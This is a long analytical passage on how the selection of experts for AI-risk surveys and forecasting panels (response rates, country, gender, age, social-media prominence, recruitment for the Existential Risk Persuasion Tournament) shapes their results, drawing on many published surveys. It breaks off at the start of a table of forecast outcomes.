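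None of these checks can show what non-respondents believe, and even a modest difference in opinion could change the headline result. If 48% of non-respondents would have given at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of respondents, the median for everyone AI Impacts could reach would be below 5%. If it were only slightly below, as it might be, the practical message would hardly change.

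The survey disproves the idea that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously, which AI Impacts gives as one of its main reasons for asking. About 1,000 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. This weaker claim is much safer because, even if everyone who did not reply would have said zero, those respondents would be nearly 6% of all the researchers AI Impacts could reach.

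O'Donovan and colleagues' survey has the same nonresponse problem, with a lower response rate and no payment, so the 3% calls for at least as much caution as the 5%. The team acknowledges that people who answer such questions are unlikely to represent all AI researchers perfectly. AI Impacts criticises the team for not reporting any attempt to measure the bias, and for excluding about a fifth of completed surveys. It also calls their choice of population opaque. That seems unfair to the 2026 paper, which explains where the names came from and how the team selected them.

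AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change. Suppose it invited a random 500 researchers, offered each of them $500, and 60% replied. If 58% of those 300 gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, the true share among all 500 would be between 35% and 75%, whatever the other 200 thought. The same calculation for the 2023 survey gives a range of 8% to 94%. Payments for the smaller survey would total about $150,000, compared with roughly $100,000 for the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 replies.

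## Age, country and gender as selection criteria

Age, country and gender are easy to record, so organisers who want a varied panel often set targets for them. A target changes the panel's answer only if people in different groups disagree, and AI researchers disagree by gender and country much more on some questions than on others. Their age seems to matter less, at least on the questions they have been surveyed on.

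### The gap between Asia and North America

The best-known regional gap comes from a 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave this a 50% chance of happening within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had taken theirs in North America.

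The gap remained after the team controlled for gender, citations, seniority and question wording. North American forecasts were then about 2.9 times as long as Asian ones, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 4.3. The team didn't adjust for employer. Differences in field probably explain little of the gap, because everyone had published at the same two conferences.

On narrower questions, the gap was often much smaller. Researchers from both regions expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in a little over ten years. For surgeons, researchers from Asia expected it to take 31 years and those from North America 41. Researchers who had studied in Europe expected AI to take over AI research itself sooner than either group did. The forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that a regional gap on one question does not reliably predict the gap on another.

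*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that put a similar question to a new group of researchers from the two conferences. Researchers who had studied in Asia again gave shorter timelines than those who had studied in North America. The paper gives the difference as 49%, but its estimate is on a logarithmic scale and converts to about 38%. Adding employer type, citations and familiarity with AI safety to the model barely changed the estimate, so employer type doesn't seem to explain the gap.

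However, Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their significant results would remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 95% interval is also wide, from 4% to 61% shorter. The result weakly supports the 2016 finding and suggests a smaller gap.

In the 2023 survey of conference authors, researchers who had studied in Asia also gave a higher median probability of extinction. This is more direct evidence of how dangerous they think advanced AI will be than a forecast of when it will arrive.

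In the 2019 survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) also asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 to 3. Place of study made almost no difference to the average rating across all the issues once the team held gender, place of work and employer fixed. Researchers who had studied in the US gave ratings 0.03 points higher than those who had studied in China.

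That average doesn't show some disagreements about particular issues. Researchers who had studied in Europe rated mass surveillance the most important of the 13 issues (2.81), while those who had studied in Asia ranked it in the lower half (2.39). The gap is nearly four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave making AI systems safe and aligned with human values 2.51, compared with 2.18 from those who had studied in North America, but that gap is less certain. These comparisons don't control for employer.

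The largest differences are in whom researchers trust. In the survey, they rated how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal).

| Organisation | Studied in China | Studied in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 1.30 (14 people) | 0.14 (27 people) |
| Tencent, a Chinese technology company | 1.59 (17 people) | 0.54 (23 people) |
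| US government | 1.00 (19 people) | 1.08 (23 people) |
| United Nations | 1.85 (19 people) | 1.73 (22 people) |
| DeepMind | 1.60 (9 people) | 1.31 (27 people) |

These groups are tiny, but that matters less when the difference between them is large. The difference on the Chinese government is nearly seven times its standard error, while the difference on DeepMind is about the same size as its standard error and could easily be chance. A panel's judgement of who should be responsible for managing AI could depend a great deal on which countries its members come from.

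### Nationality, training and workplace

Respondents in these surveys count as "Asian" if they took their first degree in Asia. Grace and colleagues note that many of them had since moved elsewhere, so the 2016 gap is weak evidence of what people working in Asia thought.

Many AI researchers live outside the region they come from. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers, 265 respondents came from Asia but only 98 lived there, so at least 167 of the 265 lived elsewhere. An organiser could therefore meet a target for people from Asia without inviting anyone who lives there. Limits on nationality, which the United Nations applies to its AI panel, have the same weakness, because a Chinese citizen who studied and works in California counts as Chinese.

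The right choice depends on what the organiser hopes to learn. Someone who wants to know how welfare offices in Jakarta use AI needs people who work in Indonesia, wherever they studied. In the governance survey, researchers working in the US, Europe or elsewhere rated the 13 issues 0.20 to 0.27 points lower than those working in China, with place of study held fixed. Where experts work may therefore affect these ratings more than where they trained. But very few respondents worked in China, and the differences were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

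Researchers often use the country of someone's first degree to guess their nationality. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this guess is wrong up to 20% of the time. Such errors make groups look more alike than they are. If a fifth of the people placed in each of two groups belonged to the other, a true gap of ten percentage points would appear as six.

Expert samples usually include too few people from lower-income countries. In the London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues heard from 714 researchers working in 47 low- and middle-income countries, or 17% of the sample. China and India accounted for 60% of these researchers, leaving about 290 people across the other 45 countries, or roughly six per country. The questionnaire was available only in English.

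A regional figure can rest largely on one country. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025) reports a survey that circulated through professional and institutional networks, and 57.8% of the responses came from Ghana. If 70% of respondents in Ghana and 30% of those elsewhere named a problem, the survey would report it as a concern of 53% of its African respondents, even though most respondents outside Ghana had not named it.

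Asia can also be underrepresented. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of people who work on language technology, compared its respondents with the membership of their main professional association. The US accounted for 58% of respondents but 35% of members, while Asia and the Pacific accounted for 8% of respondents and 26% of members. For the survey to match the membership, each answer from Asia and the Pacific would have to count more than five times as much as an American one.

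Some of the evidence from inside China comes from *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024), which polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, the country's two most prestigious universities. About 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. The students worried most about surveillance, followed by misinformation and existential risk, according to the version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum.

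An organiser who had seen only the 2019 ratings might have expected Chinese respondents to care relatively little about surveillance. The two results are compatible, because one group consisted of students in China in 2024 and the other of published researchers from all over Asia, many of whom had left. But they show the risk of inferring a country's views from whichever of its people happen to be in a sample.

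### Gender

In 2024, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports large differences between the men and women who replied.

| Share of experts who said that | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 63% | 36% |
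| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be negative | 12% | 23% |
| They are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 53% | 30% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 81% | 64% |
| AI designers take women's views into account at least somewhat well | 50% | 27% |

Pew's survey drew on a list of 8,377 people who had spoken or published at 21 AI conferences, and 12% of them completed it. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, and the list included groups such as Women in Machine Learning. Pew didn't weight the answers because no reliable count of AI experts exists to weight them to. The results therefore describe only the people who replied, of whom 74% were men and 21% were women.

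The 27-point gap between men and women on AI's impact is very unlikely to be due to chance, because with about 750 men and 210 women the margin of error is roughly seven points. Of the women who did not expect a positive impact, fewer than half expected a negative one. As many women expected equal amounts of good and harm as expected a positive impact.

Where the experts work can't explain much of the gap between men and women. Among experts at private companies, 63% expected a positive impact, compared with 55% at universities. Even if every man worked for a company and every woman for a university, this would produce a gap of only eight points. Their field is harder to rule out as an explanation. Several of the conferences focused on fairness and ethics, and if women were more likely to come from those, their field could account for part of their caution. McClain and colleagues don't break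 the answers down by gender and field together.

The 2019 governance survey is a better test of this because everyone in it had published at the same two technical conferences. With place of study, place of work and employer held fixed, men rated the 13 issues 0.28 points lower than women and people of other genders (95% interval about 0.18 to 0.39). Some of the difference therefore seems to remain among people in similar jobs. But 91% of respondents were men, so the comparison group can't have had many more than 40 people.

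Men rated every issue lower than women did, so adding women to a panel could raise every score without changing the ranking much.

Some concerns differ more between women and men. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their main worry about AI. Bias was the eighth most common worry in their sample, which was 18% women. In a sample that was half women, about 6% would have named bias, and it would have ranked fifth if the shares for other worries had stayed the same.

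Neither the 2016 nor the 2019 survey found a significant difference between men's and women's predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. But women made up only about 5% of respondents in 2016, half their share among the people who did not reply. The results are compatible with women's timelines being anywhere from 64% shorter than men's to 68% longer, so they don't rule out a large difference.

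### Age and seniority

Pew's respondents differed very little by age on the question where men and women differed widely. Among experts under 30, 57% expected a positive impact, compared with 56% of those aged 30 to 44 and 54% of those aged 45 or over. Age made more difference on some other questions. For example, 48% of the oldest group said they were equally concerned and excited about AI in daily life, compared with 35% of the youngest.

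Seniority doesn't predict timelines either. Grace and colleagues measured it by years since starting a doctorate, and Zhang and colleagues by years since a first degree. More senior researchers gave slightly longer timelines in 2016 and slightly shorter ones in 2019, but neither difference was significant. Both samples were mostly early-career researchers (the 2016 respondents had been in the field for fewer than nine years on average), so these results are weak evidence about people near retirement.

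In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared the forecasts in a collection of 95 predictions with the forecasters' life expectancies. They found no sign of the popular theory that people predict human-level AI will arrive just in time for them to see it. Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the forecaster was writing.

The survey results on seniority also count against the theory that researchers expect human-level AI to arrive shortly before their own deaths. If the theory were true, a 30-year-old would predict a date about 30 years later than a 60-year-old would, and a difference that large should have been visible in the data.

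Age can still affect a panel indirectly, because people of different ages tend to have different jobs. A 2026 study of AI's economic effects included forecasts from several groups, including 24 people who worked on AI policy at American think tanks and 38 superforecasters. Half of the policy professionals were aged 25 to 34, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. None of the policy professionals was 55 or over, but about 45% of the superforecasters were.

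An organiser drawing a panel at random from these two groups would get about 39% policy professionals. If half of the places had to go to people under 35, that share would rise to about 51%, because 12 of the 16 people under 35 worked in policy. Anyone chosen from the over-55s would be a superforecaster. Any change in the panel's answers might then seem to be due to age when it was due to profession.

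A gender target would have a similar side effect. About 95% of the superforecasters were men, compared with roughly 70% of the policy professionals, so a panel with more women would probably have fewer superforecasters. An organiser could avoid this by applying the target within each profession, but there would be very few female superforecasters to choose from.

### Two targets applied to the same survey

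Pew's figures show how much a gender target could change a result. Among the experts who identified as men or women, about 78% were men, and around 57% of all these experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. The share was 63% among men and 36% among women. If an organiser had required equal numbers of men and women, and the extra women had answered like those already in the survey, the overall figure would have been 49.5%, or about half of the experts instead of a majority.

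An age target would have barely changed the result. Only 15% of Pew's respondents were 45 or over, but if each of the three age groups had supplied a third of the answers, the share expecting a positive impact would have stayed at about 56%. Even if every respondent had been 45 or over, the share would have been 54%.

On a small panel, the effect of meeting even the gender target would be hard to notice. Raising the number of women on a panel of 40 from nine to 20 would change three people's answers on average, a shift of about seven percentage points. Two random panels of that size would differ by roughly as much. A survey of a thousand people could easily detect such a shift, but someone comparing two 40-person panels could not be sure that gender caused the difference.

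### The argument over targets

One argument for targets is that a narrow panel lacks knowledge. A speaker of Twi, a language of Ghana, is more likely than a researcher in Boston to have noticed that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in that language. O'Donovan and colleagues make the related point, from feminist sociology, that researchers from marginalised groups are likely to choose different priorities, partly because of their position in society. The difference between men and women in how serious they consider bias fits this point, but doesn't show who is right.

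Another argument for these criteria is that a group that stands to lose more than others from a technology has a claim to a say in how much risk to accept. This argument concerns a panel's legitimacy rather than its accuracy.

Critics can object that members of the same group disagree with one another, and the surveys support this. Pew's 27-point gap between men and women is large for a survey, but gender is a poor guide to what any individual thinks. If we picked one man and one woman at random from Pew's respondents, there would be a 46% chance that both or neither expected a positive impact, and a 13% chance that only the woman did.

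The same applies to countries. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese scientists who take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. These statements are not typical, since MIRI is an American institute that campaigns on the subject. One of the scientists, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI will pose a risk of human extinction in both the short term and the long term. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) describes Chinese scholars with such concerns as an influential minority. A panel with one place for someone from China will get a very different contribution from Yi Zeng than from one of the country's many optimists.

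Organisers can represent a large group by inviting several of its members, chosen partly because they disagree. A panel of 40 can't have several members from every country, but organisers could at least avoid treating its only member from Kenya as speaking for all of Kenya, or for Africa.

This matters even more when organisers publish results by group. A figure for "African experts" in the MIT Delphi study would describe two people. Pew declined to report its results by race because only about 20 of its experts were Black and about 50 were Hispanic. Instead, it held 30 long interviews with roughly equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian experts. McClain and colleagues stress that the interviews don't represent any group. The interviews can still reveal concerns that a questionnaire would miss, which is much of what supporters of targets want.

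Targets can also force organisers to recruit a much larger share of some groups than others. In a field of 1,000 experts, 100 of them women, a panel of 20 men and 20 women would need one woman in five but only one man in 45. Organisers would then invite the same women repeatedly, and some would have less experience than men who were not chosen. How much this harms accuracy depends on whether experience improves judgement about AI risk. That is far from certain, since neither seniority nor citations predicted researchers' timelines, but an organiser looking for detailed technical knowledge would have more reason to worry.

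A more basic objection is that organisers could select directly for what they want. If they want someone who understands how AI affects informal workers in Lagos, they could ask for that instead of for a Nigerian, who may have lived in Toronto for twenty years. Selecting directly is usually better when organisers know what is missing. Often they don't, because they have never met the people who could tell them. A country target is crude, but it makes organisers look outside their own network, and an outsider can easily check whether the organisers met it.

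## Social-media engagement and public prominence as selection criteria

A preference for well-known people is harder to spot than a target for country or gender because organisers rarely write it down. An engagement criterion is a rule or habit that favours experts with many followers, posts or reactions on social media. No AI panel seems to have published a minimum number of followers, let alone compared experts above the minimum with those below it. Evidence on the effects of such a rule is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from outside AI.

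### How prominence gets people onto panels

The most open method is to invite people from a published list. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wanted prominent experts whom policymakers would be inclined to consult, so their invitations to the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel included people whom TIME magazine had named among the 100 most influential in AI in 2023 or 2024. Of the 173 honorees the team identified, 12 were among the 339 experts who answered at least one of the first three surveys. This 7% response rate is close to the rate for everyone on the invitation lists.

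Twelve people can't change the average answer of a 339-person panel by much. If all 12 gave a probability 20 percentage points higher than everyone else's, they would raise the panel's unweighted mean by 0.7 points. On a panel of 40, they would raise it by six points.

Lists of famous people also change quickly. TIME (2024) reported that 91 members of its 2024 list had not been on the 2023 list, so two organisers who used lists a year apart would have invited almost entirely different people. Together the two lists should contain about 191 names, so Murphy and colleagues may have left some out. The magazine still publishes a list each year, most recently *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (TIME, 2026).

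People can also be invited because they are known for making predictions. At the start of 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked more than 2,000 people how AI would change human life by 2035. According to the center's *Being Human in 2035*, many were on the list because an earlier study had cited them among people who made predictions about the internet between 1990 and 1995. Someone who had speculated publicly about the internet thirty years earlier was therefore more likely to be invited than an equally knowledgeable person who had not. Invitees could also share the link. The center received 301 replies and calls the exercise nonscientific. Among those who answered the main question, 23% expected mostly change for the worse, 16% expected mostly change for the better, and half expected both in fairly equal measure.

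Some organisers advertise for participants on social media. For an earlier tournament on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute contacted relevant organisations but also advertised through blogs and Twitter (now X). It then screened hundreds of volunteers and picked 80 experts. Screening keeps out enthusiasts who know little about the subject, but it can't bring in experts who never saw the post.

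Prominence can also help people be selected as experts through their preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Saeri and colleagues counted well-circulated preprints as research contributions in the MIT Delphi study, and how widely a preprint circulates depends partly on who shares it. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, two X accounts with large audiences that regularly share new AI papers. They matched each shared paper with another from the same year and venue, on a similar topic and by authors of similar standing.

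| Account | Median citations of shared papers | Median citations of matched papers |
|---|---|---|
| AK | 24 | 14 |
| Aran Komatsuzaki | 31 | 12 |

Among the 13% of pairs with available review scores, the shared and unshared papers had scored similarly, which suggests that sharing itself brought in some of the extra citations. But the people who run the accounts may also be good at spotting papers that other researchers will find useful, which review scores may not capture. Weissburg and colleagues mention randomised trials in other fields that found no significant effect of tweeting on citations. They argue that AI is different because its researchers use X more and publish faster. This is plausible, but those trials could not test it.

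If two accounts can double a paper's citations, they can also affect who qualifies under a rule based on citations or circulation. This can hardly have affected the MIT panel, because only three of its 272 members qualified through research alone. It would matter more for a panel that chose members solely for their papers.

### Do popular scientists have weaker research records?

Neil Hall, a genome researcher at the University of Liverpool, worried that some scientists were famous mainly for being famous. Hall (2014), in *The Kardashian index*, proposed a half-joking measure named after the television celebrity Kim Kardashian. He took 40 scientists, chosen in no systematic way, and fitted a curve to their citations and Twitter followers:

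expected followers = 43.3 × citations^0.32

The index is a scientist's actual number of followers divided by the number expected from their citations. Hall called anyone who scored above 5 a "Science Kardashian". A scientist with 1,000 citations is expected to have about 395 followers, so one with 2,000 would score just over 5.

Hall called the exercise "just a bit of fun" and said the analysis was flawed, so nobody should treat the index as a serious test. It would be a bad way to choose a panel, because researchers can gain followers much faster than citations. A doctoral student with 100 citations would become a "Kardashian" at about 950 followers, but a professor with 10,000 citations could have more than 4,000 without becoming one. An organiser who used the index to keep out attention-seekers would therefore also keep out many young researchers who explain their work well. The index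 can't be calculated for a civil servant who has never published, because the expected following is zero.

Of the 14 women in Hall's sample, 11 had fewer followers than their citations predicted, and only one had far more. He suggested that scientists may ignore women, that women may promote themselves less, or both. Fourteen people are too few to settle this, but if the pattern holds more widely, requiring a minimum number of followers would exclude women who would qualify on citations.

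A much larger study suggests that popular scientists usually have strong research records. In *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025) matched 477,000 scientists to Twitter accounts that had mentioned research papers. Even those with few followers averaged about five times the mean number of citations for their field and cohort, and those with the most followers averaged about 15 times the mean.

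These ratios probably overstate the difference between a typical scientist who posts and a typical one who doesn't. A few very highly cited people can raise an average, and the comparison group may include many people who published a paper or two and then left research. Social-media attention may also have led to some of the citations, as Weissburg and colleagues' results suggest. Still, gaps this large make it unlikely that scientists with big followings are mostly minor researchers.

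Hall's impression may have come from the way conferences choose speakers. He had noticed people who were invited to give keynote talks because of who they were. If a conference invites some speakers for their papers and others for their audiences, the speakers with large audiences can seem to have weaker papers, even if the two are unrelated among researchers in general (Berkson's paradox).

This does not make follower counts a good guide to judgement about AI risk. A researcher can earn thousands of citations for work on image recognition without having thought much about AI catastrophes, and the surveys of AI researchers found no significant link between citations and predictions of when machines will outperform people.

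### Fame and forecasting accuracy

Between 1984 and 2003, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, ran a series of small forecasting tournaments in which 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists, made 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. In his summary, *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, he writes that the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance. Those with the biggest news-media profiles tended to do worse than their less famous colleagues.

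Famous experts also seem to have been too sure of themselves. *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's New Yorker review of Tetlock's book, quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were "more overconfident than their colleagues". One explanation is that the media choose confident people. Tetlock takes this view in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, a Knowledge at Wharton interview, where he says that an expert who wants media attention should be strident rather than diffident. Fame could also make people overconfident. Or some people may see everything through a single theory, which makes them both good on television and bad at forecasting. Tetlock found that such people forecast worse than those who drew on many ideas, especially over the long term and in their own fields.

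His results are a reason to be wary of choosing experts by fame, but they concern news media rather than social media, and politics and economics rather than AI. They also describe only a tendency, so some famous experts will have outperformed most of their less well-known colleagues.

Later research offers little direct evidence on fame. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers led a team in a much larger tournament for the US intelligence agencies, which drew over a million forecasts. The tournament identified the best forecasters by their scores, and Tetlock's summary includes no result on fame. He does suggest that even very opinionated experts become more careful when they expect someone to compare their accuracy with their rivals'. If so, famous people may do less harm on a panel that scores its members' accuracy than as television guests.

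The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could eventually test whether Tetlock's finding holds for AI, because it scores its members' forecasts. But the panel has only 12 TIME honorees, so their average score would have to differ from the other members' by more than half a standard deviation before chance became an unlikely explanation.

The most famous people in AI can have very different expectations from other experts. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel's first results, contrasts its forecasts with statements by the heads of leading AI companies. In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could push overall unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The panel's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030.

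A panel of company heads would therefore have produced much more dramatic forecasts, though not necessarily less accurate ones. Company heads see unreleased systems that most panellists don't, but they also have a commercial interest in making AI sound powerful. AI has advanced so quickly since the forecasts were made that it would be rash to assume the less famous panellists will turn out to be right.

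### Who is on a list of famous people?

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared TIME's 2023 list with the membership of a United Nations advisory body on AI and a working party of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

| | TIME list | UN body | OECD working party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 39 | 14 |
| Women | 39% | 51% | 57% |
| People of colour | 48% | 69% | 50% |
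| Work in industry | 31% | 7% | 22% |
| Based in Silicon Valley | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Top company executives | 33% | 13% | 0% |
| Billionaires | 11% | 3% | No data |

TIME's list has far more rich people and company bosses than the official bodies do. It is probably more varied than a simple ranking by fame, because more than 60 reporters and editors spent several months cutting a few hundred candidates down to 100 and deliberately looked for a mix of sectors, roles and regions. An organiser who just took the 100 AI accounts with the most followers would not be adjusting for variety in this way.

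Moreira and colleagues then compared the views of the people on the list with those of 330 members of the American public. Job loss was the most common theme in both groups. Misinformation was among the public's five main themes but not the influencers', whose five included privacy and global conflict.

The comparison between the public and the influencers is uneven because their views were collected differently. Members of the public wrote down their hopes and fears in answer to a direct question. For the influencers, the researchers picked out passages in TIME's interviews that seemed to express a hope or a fear. TIME had tailored each interview to the person's achievements, so an artist interviewed about copyright might be very afraid of misinformation without having mentioned it. Moreira and colleagues also suggest that influencers call for regulation "seemingly to deflect attention"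 from making money out of AI, but magazine interviews can't show that motive.

The study also measured whose priorities were closest to the public's. Participants chose between pairs of statements drawn from 20 of the influencers' hopes and 20 of their fears, and the researchers used these choices to produce a ranking. Influencers under 38 came closest, followed by academics and people who were not billionaires. Influencers over 38 were furthest away. The priorities of women and people of colour on the list did not closely match those of the same groups in the public, so adding famous women to a panel may do little to represent women in general.

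The study doesn't include any less famous experts, so organisers can't use it to compare them with famous ones, which is the comparison they would most like to see. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers of every level of fame differ from the public on some questions, so the gap between the people on TIME's list and the public could come from expertise, wealth or fame.

### What gets attention, and who stays quiet

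A common worry about engagement criteria is that people react most to confident posts, whether alarmed or dismissive. Suppose a field has 1,000 experts. A hundred of them loudly put the chance of some catastrophe at 20%, another hundred loudly put it at zero, and the other 800 quietly say 10%. If 30% of each loud group and 5% of the quiet experts have enough followers to qualify, the panel will have 30 alarmed members, 30 dismissive ones and 40 in between.

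The mean is 10% in both the field and the panel. But the loud experts, both alarmed and dismissive, make up 60% of the panel and only 20% of the field, so anyone watching the panel would think the field was deeply split. The panel's mean would also shift if one side attracted more followers. For example, it would rise to 12% if 40% of the alarmed experts and 20% of the dismissive ones qualified for the panel.

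It is unclear how strong this effect is in practice. Yang and colleagues found that tweets about research papers were mostly neutral in tone, which suggests that much scientific posting only shares papers. Arguments about whether AI will kill everyone may be less neutral.

An early study, *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda and Kambhampati, 2017), compared the tone of posts about AI from 9,851 expert accounts and about 33,000 general users who had tweeted about AI in February 2017. Software that counts emotional words found more positive language than negative in both groups. The balance was more favourable among experts, whose score was four times the general users' for positive words and more than twice theirs for negative words. Manikonda and Kambhampati describe the experts as more negative, which is true only of the score for negative words. The general users' most common AI topic was how automation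 would affect the future (37% of their AI tweets), while the experts' was how to build AI systems (25%).

The study predates ChatGPT by more than five years, so its findings are now mainly of historical interest. It also does not show whether the gloomier or more excited posts gained their writers more followers, which is what matters when experts are selected by engagement.

Selecting experts by social-media engagement or public prominence would miss people whose jobs limit what they can say in public. Staff at AI companies often can't discuss their work, and civil servants may need permission to comment in public at all. Murphy and colleagues mention that several of their panellists skip some questions because they have inside information. If people hold back in a confidential survey, they will presumably hold back much more on X. Yet some of them know things about unreleased systems or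 planned regulations that no popular commentator knows.

Language and censorship also exclude some experts. China blocks X and Facebook, the two platforms in Yang and colleagues' study, so a researcher in Beijing could have a huge audience on WeChat and no followers on X. In Manikonda and Kambhampati's expert sample, the ten most common locations were all in the United States or Western Europe. India was the second most common location among the general users but wasn't in the experts' top ten. The search method probably contributed to this, because it started from a hand-picked list and looked for English words in people's profiles. But an organiser searching X for experts would probably do much the same. Adding up followers across platforms doesn't solve the problem, because 10,000 followers on one may mean something different from 10,000 on another.

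People who are active on the same platform also read each other. Manikonda and Kambhampati found their thousands of experts by starting with 100 and looking at whom they followed, which only works if experts follow one another. Accounts that recommend papers also share many of the same ones. AK, for example, shared 65% of the papers that Komatsuzaki shared. Experts picked for their activity on X have probably seen many of the same papers and reactions to them, so their errors may be more alike. If the correlation between errors rose from 0.2 to 0.3, a 40-person panel would be equivalent to 3.1 independent experts instead of 4.5.

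### The case for looking at social media

Social media can turn up people that a publication search would miss. TIME's 2024 list included Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old who campaigns for legal protection for victims of deepfakes, and 11% of the people on the 2023 list worked in the arts. Such people could tell a panel on the harms of fake images things that another computer science professor wouldn't.

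Choosing experts by social-media engagement may also be fairer than inviting those who appear in the news. Yang and colleagues looked at 20.9 million papers from 2012 to 2019 and compared how much attention went to the world's top 50 universities.

| | Share belonging to the top 50 universities |
|---|---|
| Papers | 21.3% |
| Citations | 31.3% |
| Twitter coverage | 30.5% |
| News coverage | 42.7% |

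By this measure, Twitter mentions favoured elite universities about as much as citations did, and much less than news coverage did. On Twitter, 27.5% of papers were mentioned at least once, compared with 3.3% in the news. News outlets gave less coverage to papers by all-women teams, and the gap on Twitter was substantially smaller.

These figures describe papers rather than people, and the study didn't look at career stage or nationality. The claim that social media helps organisers find younger researchers therefore rests mostly on the common-sense idea that a good explanation can attract readers long before its author has many citations. That seems right to me, but it is a better reason to read what people post than to count their followers.

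Being able to explain a view is useful on some panels. Experts in a Delphi study influence each other through written reasons, and a minister's adviser has to explain things in a way the minister understands. An organiser can also read someone's old posts to see how they argue and whether they admit mistakes. An organiser can't learn any of this from a follower count, and most of a person's followers may have come for unrelated posts, such as jokes or opinions about football.

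Prominence is the right criterion when a survey organiser wants to know what influential people think. Murphy and colleagues sought out prominent experts partly because policymakers are likely to consult them. The heads of AI companies make decisions that affect everyone's risk, whether or not they forecast well. Surveying these people can show what governments are likely to hear and what companies are likely to do. But if the organiser calls them "AI experts", readers will probably take their answers as an estimate of the risk itself.

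## Forecasting panels: who is recruited and who proves accurate

Opinion surveys can show that experts disagree, but not which of them are right. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens, so they can show whether the choice of experts affects a panel's accuracy as well as its opinions. So far, the evidence covers forecasts of technical progress much better than forecasts of catastrophe.

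### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity and try to change each other's minds. One of its recruitment notices, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members take existential risk very seriously. The institute wanted people who had studied the subject "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered $2,000 to $10,000 and used the sign-up form to ask applicants about their views on existential risk.

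This was a sensible way to find people willing to do a lot of work, but it didn't produce a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report that a reader quotes in a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the institute's summary of the results. The two groups therefore differed in their involvement with effective altruism as well as in their knowledge and forecasting records.

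The table shows some of their median forecasts for 2100, taken from that page and from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* In these forecasts, "catastrophe" means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
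| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% | 5.7 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, as the institute says, but as a ratio, the gap on extinction from nuclear war is almost as large as the gap on extinction from AI. People who gave high estimates for one risk tended to do so for the others. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore be a more general disagreement about how readily to expect disaster.

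Participants debated in teams for four months and could earn money by persuading others, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The format may be partly to blame. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and said his team was a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames.

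Another reader of the announcement cites dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. At those rates, the experts' share of the participants fell from 47% to about 35%, so a combined estimate would have moved towards the superforecasters' view even if nobody had changed their mind.

### Who has been right so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

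| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
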